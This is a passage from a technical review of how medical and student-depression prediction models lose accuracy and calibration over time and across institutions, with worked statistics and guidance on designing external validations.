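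The eGFR codes were among 242 outcomes in a much larger search. For each year from 2015 to 2020, Ji and colleagues trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on held-out data from the current year. They counted a task (one outcome in one year) as shifted if the newer model's AUC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

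Comparing an older model with one from the current year helps distinguish an outdated model from a year in which the outcome is harder to predict. Tracking only the older model's AUC can mislead in both directions. The 2019 model for colonoscopies had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, which hid the fact that a 2020 model did much better. The 2017 model for slow blood clotting had a lower AUC in 2018 than in 2017, but a 2018 model did no better, so retraining would not have helped.

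Of the 1,010 tasks, 98 (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020. So before the pandemic, a one-year-old model was usually about as good as a new one.

The change could be far larger for some groups of patients than for the whole population. In 2019, the share of people who had an inpatient consultation in the following three months fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among people with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model that had learned the old rate would overestimate these patients' risk about fourfold. In 2016, the share of people who went on to receive nursing care rose from 0.35% to 0.89%, and among those who had just left a nursing facility, it rose from 16% to 55%.

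Ji and colleagues also searched for such groups automatically. They compared the two models' errors on each person and trained a decision tree to predict where the older model did worse. They found at least one subpopulation with a shift in 93.0% of tasks.

That figure probably overstates the problem, because the tree could use the outcome to define a group. Suppose two models differ only by chance, and the newer one gives women slightly higher risks. In a group of women who had the outcome and men who did not, the newer model will rank people better, even if nothing has changed between the two years. A doctor also couldn't tell in advance who belongs to such a group. The heart-failure example is more useful, because the diagnosis is already in the record when the model makes its prediction.

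### Another region, another hospital

In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) tested how well risk models transfer between regions of England. They used the records of 1.1 million patients to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. Their models included QRISK3, an established British risk score that they refitted to these data, and BEHRT, a neural network that processes a patient's medical history in chronological order. They trained the models on data that excluded three northern regions, then applied them to patients in those regions.

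For heart failure, QRISK3's AUC fell from 0.895 in internal validation to 0.883 in the northern regions, while the AUC of BEHRT, a neural network, fell from 0.954 to 0.909. For the other two diseases, QRISK3's AUC fell by less than 0.01 and BEHRT's by up to 0.025. BEHRT lost more accuracy but remained clearly more accurate than QRISK3, so the size of a drop is a poor basis for choosing between models. The test was also mild, because all the regions belong to the same health service.

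Results from two models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, give very different impressions of how well such models work in new settings. *ECG-LabWAS* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on emergency patients at Stanford to detect abnormal blood tests from a single ECG lead, then applied it unchanged to 115,921 patients from MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. The mean AUC across 33 abnormalities was 0.692 at Stanford and 0.675 in Boston. The AUC for raised NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, barely changed (0.841 and 0.838), but for raised potassium it fell from 0.715 to 0.637.

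The average loss of 0.017 understates the true loss, because Liu and colleagues selected the 33 abnormalities from 89 candidates partly by requiring an AUC above 0.60 in both hospitals. This excluded any abnormality whose AUC fell to 0.60 or below in Boston. Turning the scores into yes-or-no results also worked badly in at least one case. Among ECGs from Boston intensive-care patients with a measured white blood cell count, the count was abnormal in 52%, but the model classified only 28% as abnormal. Its classification matched the measurement 53% of the time, little better than chance.

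Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection*, report a much larger loss using only data from Boston. Their network detects normal ECGs and 12 heart conditions. They developed it on the earliest 90% of 384,877 MIMIC-IV recordings and used the latest 10% for temporal validation. The mean AUC was 0.845 on an internal test set, drawn at random from the earliest 90%, and 0.715 on the latest 10%.

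| Diagnosis | AUC, internal test | AUC, latest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.907 | 0.862 |
| Heart failure | 0.887 | 0.845 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.794 | 0.654 |
| Mitral valve disease | 0.771 | 0.578 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.797 | 0.569 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to changes over time in equipment, recording and labelling. But a random split of recordings can put ECGs from the same patient in both the training set and the internal test set. The network could then partly recognise the patient instead of the disease, just as the random forest on GLOBEM data could often identify individual students. The AUC fell most for rare diagnoses, which is also where this would inflate the internal AUC most, because a few patients with many ECGs can supply a large share of the cases.

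The time order is doubtful too. MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy, and Guo and colleagues note that only the three-year periods are in the right order across patients. If the "latest" 10% were chosen by the shifted dates, much of the 0.130 drop may come from testing on new patients rather than on later years. Liu and colleagues avoided the first problem by assigning each Stanford patient to only one part of the data.

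### When ranking survives and the probabilities fail

Li and colleagues also trained their models on patients from 2000 or earlier and tested them on patients from the following decade. The AUC declined gradually as the gap between training and test years widened, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. Calibration worsened most for heart failure, as one would expect from prior shift, since it was the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially.

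Training on newer data each year kept the AUC within 2% but hardly improved calibration. This is partly because researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a patient has developed heart failure, so a model for use in 2005 can be trained only on patients who entered the data by 2000. Even the newest possible model therefore reflects an incidence that is several years old.

Developers may also add predictors when they update a model. Hippisley-Cox included new risk factors in QR4, the successor to QRISK3, which was derived from data on 9.98 million UK adults and validated on data from 6.79 million. A study that compares several versions therefore can't attribute the differences between them to the age of the data alone. This limitation applies to *Temporal External Validation and External Validation* (2026), in which OHDSI, an international research network, tests QRISK 1 to 4 on databases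 from several countries.

Kopanitsa provides the most detailed evidence on models in routine use. He followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. System A predicts transfers to intensive care, B predicts sepsis, C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D uses scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days.

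| System | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The slope in the table is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. The sepsis system's calibration intercept, which should be 0, fell from 0.01 to -0.41. By the usual definition, this means that the odds of sepsis were about a third lower than predicted, so a typical patient with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 7%.

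Calibration often worsens before AUC does, but not always. In the first six months, the sepsis system's AUC fell by only 0.01, well within its margin of error, but its calibration slope had already dropped to 0.86. Staff who monitored only the AUC would have seen no reason for concern. Because the system sent alerts at a fixed threshold, inflated risks could have led to unnecessary alerts. System D's AUC, in contrast, fell by 0.03 over the same period, while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

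Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened as more inputs were missing when the model ran, for example because laboratory results were pending or staff had not finished their notes. In system A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a calibration slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding figure for changes in patient demographics was 0.05.

Two years of data from one organisation can't establish that missing inputs were the cause, since anything else that worsened over the same months could produce a similar association. But the rate of sepsis stayed between 6.4% and 7.0%, so the overestimation probably came from changed inputs rather than from a fall in sepsis. Using a model can also distort its evaluation. If a warning from system A prompts doctors to treat a patient early and she avoids intensive care, her high predicted risk counts as an error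 because the outcome didn't occur.

Sepsis alerts have failed in other hospitals too. Ji and colleagues recount that the University of Michigan Hospital had to deactivate one in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its patient population and the model began to give spurious alerts. Kopanitsa cites external evaluations which found that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used proprietary system, ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated. These results may not reflect any change over time, because a model can perform badly in a new hospital from the first day.

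### Why some models hold up

*Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did not lose accuracy in a later year. The model predicts death within 180 days of admission to a long-term care facility in Taiwan. Tsai, Wu and colleagues built it on 23,901 residents admitted from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 6,216 admitted in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 in internal validation and 0.90 in the 2024 test.

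Calibration also held up fairly well, even though the share of residents who died rose from 22.1% to 28.7%. Predicted and observed risks agreed closely, except for mild deviations at high risks. This suggests that the 2024 residents were frailer in ways that the model's inputs captured. If the death rate had risen without any change in the inputs, the average predicted risk would have stayed near 22%, well below the actual rate.

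A short gap between training and testing is one possible explanation. Tsai and colleagues tested their model on data from the next year, while Guo and colleagues tested their oldest networks on patients from at least seven years later. The claims data also suggest that a one-year gap usually does little harm. However, a short gap doesn't guarantee that a model will hold up, since Kopanitsa's systems lost calibration within months.

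Whether a model holds up seems to depend more on what its data measure. In Taiwan, the outcome was death, and the most influential inputs were frequent hospital stays, difficulty with daily activities and weight loss. Apart from the hospital stays, these depend little on billing codes or hospital policy. Guo and colleagues' models held up better for death than for sepsis or long stays. Strain on the heart was as visible in Boston's ECGs as in Stanford's. Many of the large changes in the claims data involved outcomes that depend on someone's decision or on record-keeping, such as consultations, nursing care and eGFR codes.

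System D lost 0.07 in AUC even though it relied on direct measurements of the body from CT and MR scans. Its calibration was worst in periods when the availability of its inputs had changed most. Such measurements are of little use to a model if they arrive late, incomplete or in a different form. The Taiwanese facilities all entered their data in the same assessment system, which may have protected the model there from this kind of disruption.

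Some of the apparent stability may also come from excluding certain residents. Tsai and colleagues excluded those who left a facility within six months if their later status was unknown. Many of them were presumably alive, so the exclusion raises the measured death rate. A change in how often residents left could therefore account for part of the increase in 2024. The exclusion could also make prediction easier by removing people whose outcome was uncertain.

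No study here varied the time gap, the type of outcome and the data pipeline separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Wearable models of depression may keep their accuracy because the sensors record the body directly, but they may also lose it because the sensors' software changes from year to year and the outcome is a questionnaire score.

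## Do depression models trained on one student cohort work on the next?

Depression models trained on one student cohort mostly do not work on the next. In the two main benchmarks on student data, they do only slightly better than chance on a cohort they were not trained on. Both benchmarks are called GLOBEM and date from 2022, so their results are easy to mix up.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *GLOBEM* (2022), describe a software platform for comparing depression models, which they tried out on students at two US universities in the springs of 2018 and 2019. The public dataset, described in a separate paper, covers one university from 2018 to 2021, so it spans the start of the pandemic but can't be used to test whether models transfer between institutions. Both papers include that university's 2018 and 2019 cohorts and call them DS1 and DS2. DS3 and DS4 are the other university's cohorts in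 the platform paper, but the 2020 and 2021 cohorts in the dataset paper.

### Two universities before the pandemic

The second university contributed 93 students in 2018 and 152 in 2019. Its researchers inferred activity and sleep from phone sensors, such as the accelerometer, microphone and light sensor, rather than from Fitbits. To give every model the same inputs, Xu and colleagues kept only location, phone use, activity and sleep, and dropped Bluetooth, calls and audio. The models used 28 days of data to predict whether a student's weekly questionnaire would show at least mild depressive symptoms. The rate of such symptoms was 44% and 50% in the first university's two cohorts, and 36% and 38% in the second's. Testing a model across universities therefore changes the sensors and the rate of depression as well as the students.

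Xu and colleagues rebuilt nine published depression models and first tested them on held-out students from the same cohort. On average, the models scored 19 percentage points below their published results. Missing sensors explain part of the gap, but two models lost more than 20 points even though all their inputs were available.

Of the nine models, the one by Chikersal and colleagues was the most accurate on the weekly task. It selects features that predict depression consistently, trains a separate model for each sensor and combines their predictions. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.59 on new students from the same cohort. Xu and colleagues then trained it on three cohorts and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each cohort. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, and the AUC was 0.541, the highest of any existing method.

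Methods designed to generalise, such as invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training, did no better. These two had also brought little benefit on Guo and colleagues' intensive-care data. The best AUC among 15 neural networks, which included both these methods and simpler ones, was 0.523.

The much larger apparent drop for the Chikersal model in the paper's summary table, from 0.749 to 0.541, comes from comparing different metrics on different tasks. The table lists both numbers as AUC, but 0.749 is a balanced accuracy for predicting a single questionnaire at the end of term. Xu and colleagues did not test that task across cohorts because one label per student is too few to train neural networks.

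### A puzzle with shuffled days

Xu and colleagues also developed a new method, Reorder, based on the premise that people have different routines but almost everyone's behaviour has some continuity from day to day. Reorder trains one network to predict depression and, at the same time, to work out the order of shuffled days.

The method cuts a student's 28-day table into ten pieces of about three days and shuffles them. Ten pieces have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the researchers picked 200 in advance. The network has to identify which of the 200 produced the shuffled table. For example, if a student's bedtime drifts from midnight to 3 a.m. over the month, a piece with bedtimes around 1 a.m. probably comes before a piece with bedtimes around 2 a.m. Both tasks use the same internal summary of the data, and training minimises

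(error in predicting depression) + α × (error in identifying the order),

where α sets the weight of the puzzle. The hope is that a summary that captures how days follow one another will also suit students in other cohorts. The network solved 30.5% of the puzzles in training, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. In the test on a new cohort, it receives the days in their real order and only predicts depression.

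Reorder's AUC on left-out cohorts was 0.575, compared with 0.516 for the same type of network without the puzzle. Reorder also creates extra training examples by blending real ones, but blending alone gave an AUC of 0.517, so most of the gain probably comes from the puzzle.

The gain is still small in practice. Reorder's balanced accuracy was 0.552. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55 and 45 of 100 students had depression, the model would flag about 50 students, and 25 of them would have depression. Picking 50 students at random would find 22 or 23 with depression.

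### Person, year or institution?

To find out what makes transfer hard, Xu and colleagues varied how the training and test data differed. The best AUC was 0.531 when they trained on one university and tested on the other, and 0.542 when they trained on one year and tested on the other. It rose to 0.616 when they repeated the test across years with only the students who had taken part in both years, 23 at one university and 58 at the other.

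They conclude that differences between people are a bigger obstacle than changes in the same people from one year to the next. Of the 26 models, 22 did better when the students were the same, so the direction of the result is fairly consistent, but its size is much less certain. With 81 students, about 40% of whom have depression, the standard error of an AUC near chance is roughly 0.07 if each student counts once, which is as large as the gain. Repeated questionnaires reduce the error somewhat, but repeated answers from one student carry less information than the same number of answers from different students.

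The gain also doesn't prove that the link between behaviour and mood is stable within a person. If a student had depression last year and her habits identify her in the data, a model can predict depression again and will often be right. The difference between 0.531 and 0.542 is too small to establish that prediction is harder at a new university than in a new year.

### Four tests at one university

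In their dataset paper, Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms, including Reorder, on the weekly questionnaires from 2018 to 2021. They used four set-ups:

- **Past/future:** train on the first 80% of each student's data and test on the last 20%, within one cohort.
- **Leave one dataset out:** train on three cohorts and test on the fourth.
- **Pre/post-COVID:** train on 2018 and 2019 and test on 2020 and 2021, then swap them.
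- **Overlapping users:** train on returning students in one cohort and test on the same students in other cohorts.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of four models.

| Model | Past/future | Leave one out | Pre/post-COVID | Overlapping users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu et al.-I | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| Chikersal et al. | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
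| Saeb et al. | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.565 |

Xu et al.-I searches for combinations of behaviours at particular times of day that distinguish students with depression from the rest. It had the best past/future score within a cohort but did no better than chance on a new one, so a researcher who chose a model by that score would have picked one that did not transfer. The Saeb model, a simple logistic regression on two-week averages of location and phone use, scored poorly within a cohort but did as well on a new one as the much more complex Chikersal model.

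Reorder still performed best on left-out cohorts, with an AUC of 0.563 compared with 0.555 for the best older method. This lead of 0.008 was smaller than its 0.034 lead in the platform paper.

Even these low scores may overstate how well the models work on new students, because when 2021 is the left-out cohort, 115 of its 195 students also appear in the training data.

The pandemic made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Training on cohorts from before the pandemic and testing on later ones, or the reverse, gave a balanced accuracy 0.022 lower for Reorder and 0.008 lower for the Chikersal model than training on three cohorts and testing on the fourth. Part of that loss could come from having only two cohorts to train on.

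The results for overlapping users are too erratic to support a precise conclusion. The Saeb model's AUC was 0.658 and 0.685 for the first two cohorts, 0.330 for the third, which is much worse than guessing, and 0.582 for the fourth. Reorder was steadier, but its AUC was also much higher for the first two cohorts (0.673 and 0.699) than for the later two (0.526 and 0.517). Training on data from the same students may therefore have helped mainly before the pandemic, though with so few returning students this could be chance.

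### Why a past/future split flatters a model

A past/future split is a weak test of whether a model keeps working over time. The test data comes later than the training data, but it covers only about the last two weeks of a ten-week term, and the model has already been trained on data and questionnaire answers from the same students.

The inputs also overlap, because each questionnaire is paired with data from the 28 days before it, so two questionnaires a week apart share 21 days of data. Unless the researchers removed the shared days, each student's first test example contained mostly the same data as their last training example.

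A model can also do well by recognising students. The random forest trained to identify people in the GLOBEM data was right up to 46% of the time. Suppose a student's depression status in the last two weeks matches her usual status 80% of the time. A model that recognises 46% of students, repeats their usual status and guesses at random for the rest would be right in 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 64% of cases. That is about as good as the Chikersal model and Reorder in the past/future test, even though this model would contain no information about how behaviour relates to depression.

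The two papers together allow a rough check, because both tested the older models on DS1 and DS2. The platform paper tested them on new students from the same cohort, while the dataset paper tested them on familiar students and on new cohorts. Averaged over DS1 and DS2, the balanced accuracies were:

| Model | Same students, later weeks | New students, same cohort | Left-out cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
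| Xu et al.-I | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Chikersal et al. | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Xu et al.-I lost most of its accuracy when tested on new students, which suggests that it had relied on recognising individual students. The Chikersal model lost little accuracy with new students and more when the cohort changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the platform paper used fewer sensors, which could have lowered the figures in the middle column. Still, it suggests that the main cause of lost accuracy differs between models.

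### Results from 2026

Newer methods use large language models. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small one to turn 14 days of sensor data into a written description and then predict a student's score from the description alone. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its prediction was close to the real score. The idea is that "fewer outings than usual" may mean the same thing in two cohorts even if the raw numbers differ.

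They left out one of the 2019 to 2021 cohorts at a time and predicted the depression and anxiety halves of the PHQ-4, each scored from 0 to 6. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and real scores.

| Method | MAE, depression | MAE, anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSRL | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| Reorder | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Linear regression | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.0, untrained on these data | 1.68 | 1.37 |

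TimeSRL had the lowest error, but the table doesn't show whether any of these methods is useful. Many students have low scores, so guessing the same low number for everyone can give a small error. For example, if ten students score 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5, always guessing 1 gives an MAE of 1.1. Fan and colleagues don't report the error of a constant guess on the real data, so we can't tell how much the sensor data helped in reaching an MAE of 1.22. That MAE also can't be converted into an AUC or balanced accuracy.

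The 0.04-point lead over Reorder on depression is statistically significant in their analysis. However, they appear to have resampled individual predictions rather than students, which makes a result look more certain than it is when each student contributes several weeks of data. They also say the cohorts share no students, but according to the dataset paper, 113 students in the 2021 cohort had taken part in 2019 or 2020.

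Fan and colleagues also trained TimeSRL on College Experience, a study of students at another US college, and applied it to GLOBEM without further training. This is a demanding test because the two studies used different sensors and features. The MAE for anxiety was 1.29, close to the 1.24 from training on GLOBEM itself, but the MAE for depression was 1.43, compared with 1.22. Reorder could use only the features that the researchers managed to match between the studies, and its MAE for depression was 3.19. Always guessing 3 on the 0-to-6 scale would do better, because that guess is never off by more than 3 points. Something evidently went wrong in the transfer, so Reorder's result is a poor baseline for comparison.

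*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model without any training. The model receives a student's sensor data from two 14-day periods, the student's questionnaire score at the end of the first period, and a summary of research on behaviour and mental health. It assesses sleep, activity, mobility and phone use in separate prompts. Further prompts have it combine these assessments and predict whether the student's symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened by a second questionnaire, at least 50 days after the first.

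On 124 GLOBEM students, OAK-Mind's balanced accuracy for changes in depression was 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the best model trained on other students' data. This isn't directly comparable with Reorder's 0.573 for overlapping users, because OAK-Mind has three classes, where chance is 0.33, and Reorder has two, where chance is 0.5. OAK-Mind's lead for depression was smaller on macro F1 (0.46 against 0.44), which penalises false alarms as well as missed cases in each class. For anxiety, its lead in balanced accuracy was only 0.43 to 0.42.

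The first questionnaire score alone helps predict the direction of change, because a student who scores 0 can't improve and one who scores 6 can't get worse. Every method that Ji and colleagues compare also uses sensor data, except for always guessing the most common class, so it is unclear how much the sensors add to that score. They also split students at random rather than by year, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained models would work on a later cohort.

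### Why is transfer so weak?

One explanation is that phone and Fitbit data contain little information about depression. The strongest correlations that held in all four cohorts were only a little above 0.1. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution and half of students have depression, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. Two complex models, the Chikersal model and Reorder, had AUCs of 0.555 and 0.563 on left-out cohorts, which is about what a single stable feature, such as short sleep, might achieve alone.

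Noisy labels also lower the scores. The substitute questionnaire rule for 2018 agreed with the PHQ-4 only 74.5% of the time. If such errors are random and equally common in both directions, a model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.60 would score 0.55. But Reorder did no worse on 2018 than on the other cohorts (0.548, compared with an average of 0.547), so the substitute label can't be the main problem. In all the cohorts, a one-point difference on a short questionnaire can move a student across the cut-off and change the label.

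When a model's accuracy falls on new students or a new cohort, the model must have learned something that was true only of its training data. Weak signals and noisy labels don't explain the drop, because they limit accuracy within a cohort too.

With thousands of possible features and a few hundred students, many patterns will fit the training data by chance. In the platform paper, Reorder's AUC was 0.749 on its training data and 0.575 on cohorts left out of training. Stopping the training earlier would not have solved the problem, because even when Xu and colleagues used the test cohort itself to choose when to stop, no network had an AUC above 0.582.

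Individual differences could produce the same drop. Staying at home may be a sign of low mood in one student and of an approaching exam in another. Data from more students should help if the samples are too small, but will help only up to a point if the link between behaviour and mood differs from person to person. In that case, a model will also need some questionnaire answers from each new user. The GLOBEM cohorts are too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

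Real change over time probably also plays a part. The relationship between morning phone use and depression reversed after the pandemic began, and Ji and colleagues cite another study in which the link between phone use and anxiety varied across years. But models can fail to transfer without a change that large. All the platform paper's data come from before the pandemic, and its models did no better on new cohorts than those in the dataset paper.

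The most plausible explanation is that models score below about 0.6 AUC on new cohorts because the signal common to most students is weak, and score higher within a cohort largely because they learn patterns specific to its members. Xu and colleagues suggest adapting a model to each new user with questionnaire answers from her first few weeks. A past/future split would then be the right test, provided that no day appears on both sides of it. But the model would have to beat a rule that uses no sensor data and simply predicts that a student's next answer will be the same as her last.

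## How should an external validation be designed and read?

One GLOBEM model had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 on later weeks from students in its training data and 0.50 on new cohorts. Because the choice of test can change a score this much, researchers need to settle the design of an external validation before they compute any scores. The same applies to temporal validation.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides external validation into five steps: obtain a suitable dataset, compute the predictions, measure their accuracy, assess their clinical usefulness, and report the results. For the last step, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist that replaces a 2015 version and covers both regression and machine learning.

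### Freeze the whole pipeline

Researchers should test the model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting it to the new cohort only shows whether a similar model can work there.

The specification covers every step from the raw data to the decision. For the hypothetical Fitbit wearer, that includes the six sleep summaries, the rule for filling a missing night, the average of 6.9 hours and standard deviation of 1.0 used for scaling, the network, and the probability cutoff for a "yes". Suppose students in the new cohort sleep 7.4 hours on average. With the frozen average, a student who sleeps 6.4 hours gets a value of -0.5. If the researchers recalculate the average, she gets -1.0, and her predicted risk changes although her sleep has not. A clinic couldn't do this for its first patient, because it wouldn't know the new average yet.

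Researchers can just as easily tune the threshold by accident. If they try many thresholds on the validation cohort and report the best one, part of the resulting balanced accuracy is luck. Missing values are harder to handle because most developers don't specify what to do about them. In that case, Riley and colleagues suggest testing several plausible methods.

An incomplete description of a model can make external validation impossible. In *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia*, researchers could test only 24 of 131 published models, because of poor reporting and because the validation datasets lacked some of the predictors. Under TRIPOD+AI, developers should provide the full model as a formula, code or software, which would solve the reporting problem but not the missing predictors.

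### Choose a cohort that differs in a known way

The validation cohort should represent the people the model is meant for. For a university counselling service, that means next year's students. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there doesn't show whether a model works for younger or older patients.

Riley and colleagues distinguish between testing a model's reproducibility, on people similar to the discovery cohort, and testing its transportability, on a deliberately different population. Researchers should say which one they are testing and compare the ages, predictors and outcome rates of the discovery and validation cohorts. For example, testing a 2018–2019 GLOBEM model on the 2021 cohort involves a later year, a new Fitbit and a pandemic all at once.

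This comparison also helps explain a lower AUC. A model has more trouble ranking people who resemble each other, so its AUC can drop even if the predictors work as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues describe a validation of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. After adjustment for differences in patient characteristics, the median was 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore came from testing the models on clinical-trial participants, who were a more uniform group.

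A good validation result can also mislead. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips from patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital variables, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently learned a lot about how the hospital handled suspected fractures, so validation at a second hospital that handled them the same way might have reproduced the AUC of 0.78.

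### Keep familiar people out of the test

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training, as in GLOBEM's past/future split, where a model could recognise individual students.

Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, measured the effect in recordings of the force of people's feet on the ground as they walked. The recordings came from 165 people, 93 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Models used 1.28 seconds of this signal to predict a later stretch of 0.32 seconds. The table gives the prediction error, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1 for always predicting the average.

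| Test data | GRU | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recordings, overlapping stretches | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.144 |
| Same recordings, no overlap | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.160 |
| New people | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

Removing the overlap raised the GRU's error by 0.017, and testing on new people raised it by another 0.057, so removing only the overlap would have left most of the problem in place. A researcher relying on the leaky test would also have picked the wrong model, because the GRU had the lowest error of the three types of neural network on people in the training data and the highest on new people.

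Testing on a new recording still leaks information if the training data include another recording of the same person. Among 54 people with at least two recordings, the GRU's error was 0.218 when the training data contained nothing from the person being tested and 0.156 when they contained another of that person's recordings. A student who returns to GLOBEM for a second year creates the same kind of leak, though the size of the effect may be very different for depression, because these models predicted fractions of a second of walking.

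Excluding returning students greatly shrinks the test set. Suppose a team builds a model on the 2018 and 2019 cohorts and tests it on the 2020 and 2021 cohorts, which nominally have 137 + 195 = 332 participants. Only 67 students joined the study in 2020 and 80 in 2021, so 147 people remain once the team excludes everyone who took part in 2018 or 2019, as TRIPOD+AI's definition of evaluation data requires.

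The team shouldn't exclude people merely because their data have gaps if future users' data will have gaps too. When Subramanian hid half of each stretch of input data, the transformer's error on new people rose from 0.18 to 0.61. The model's uncertainty estimate fell by about half, so it would not have revealed the larger error.

### Work out the precision in advance

Suppose the team doesn't exclude anyone, 149 of the 332 participants have depression, and the model's AUC is 0.61. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUC in 1982. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of people with the outcome and n₀ for the number without it,

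SE² = [A(1 - A) + (n₁ - 1)(Q₁ - A²) + (n₀ - 1)(Q₂ - A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Here Q₁ = A/(2 - A) approximates the probability that the model ranks two random people with the outcome above one without it. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that it ranks one person with the outcome above two without it. The formula includes these terms because the 149 × 183 = 27,267 pairs compared in the AUC come from only 332 people, so they are far from independent.

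With A = 0.61, Q₁ is 0.439 and Q₂ is 0.462. The numerator is 0.24 + 9.88 + 16.40 = 26.52. Dividing by 27,267 gives 0.00097, and the square root of that, 0.031, is the standard error. The 95% interval is 0.61 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 0.55 to 0.67.

The model is therefore probably better than chance but may be no better than a single stable feature such as short sleep. This interval is too narrow, because some students are in both cohorts and the formula counts them twice. With only the 147 new students and the same rate of depression, the standard error is 0.047 and the interval is 0.52 to 0.70. If each student contributes several questionnaires, researchers should compute the interval by resampling whole students rather than individual questionnaires.

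A team can do this calculation before it sees any results. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the acceptable width of each interval, then calculating the sample size from it. If the dataset already exists, as GLOBEM does, researchers can instead calculate how precise the results will be and decide whether the test is worth doing.

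One example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. Estimating its AUC, expected to be 0.77, with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients. Estimating its calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The older rule of thumb, at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, would have given much too small a sample.

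Assessing calibration requires more people because a small sample can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated version of the covid model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from 0 to about 30%.

Weak models need even larger samples. A well-calibrated depression model with an AUC of 0.61 gives nearly everyone a risk between about 27% and 65%, and this narrow range makes the calibration slope hard to estimate. By a rough calculation, its margin of error would be about ±0.55 with 332 people, and reaching the ±0.15 of the covid example would take more than 4,000. The four GLOBEM cohorts together have 497 people, enough to detect a large error in the average predicted risk but too few to estimate the slope precisely.

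### Measure calibration with more than one number

Statisticians measure calibration on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), where a risk of 50% is 0, 75% is 1.1 and 90% is 2.2. They fit the line

log-odds of the actual risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

to the outcomes in the validation cohort. The calibration slope is b, ideally 1. For the calibration intercept, also called calibration-in-the-large, they fix b at 1 and estimate only a, ideally 0.

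If a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, the predictions are too extreme. The actual risk is 75% among people with a predicted risk of 90%, and 25% among those with a predicted risk of 10%. This often happens when developers fit a complex model to a small discovery cohort, because the model fits chance patterns in that cohort as if they were strong predictors.

Two examples from Riley and colleagues show why one number is not enough to judge calibration. A model for death within 30 days of a heart attack predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths among 38,642 patients, but its calibration slope was 0.72 because it overestimated risks above 20%. A model for breast cancer recurrence had a slope of 1.10, close to the ideal of 1, but 27% more women had one than it predicted.

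Riley and colleagues therefore recommend plotting actual against predicted risk as a smooth curve. Many researchers plot only ten group averages. In the heart-attack example, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, so a plot of the averages would have hidden most of the error.

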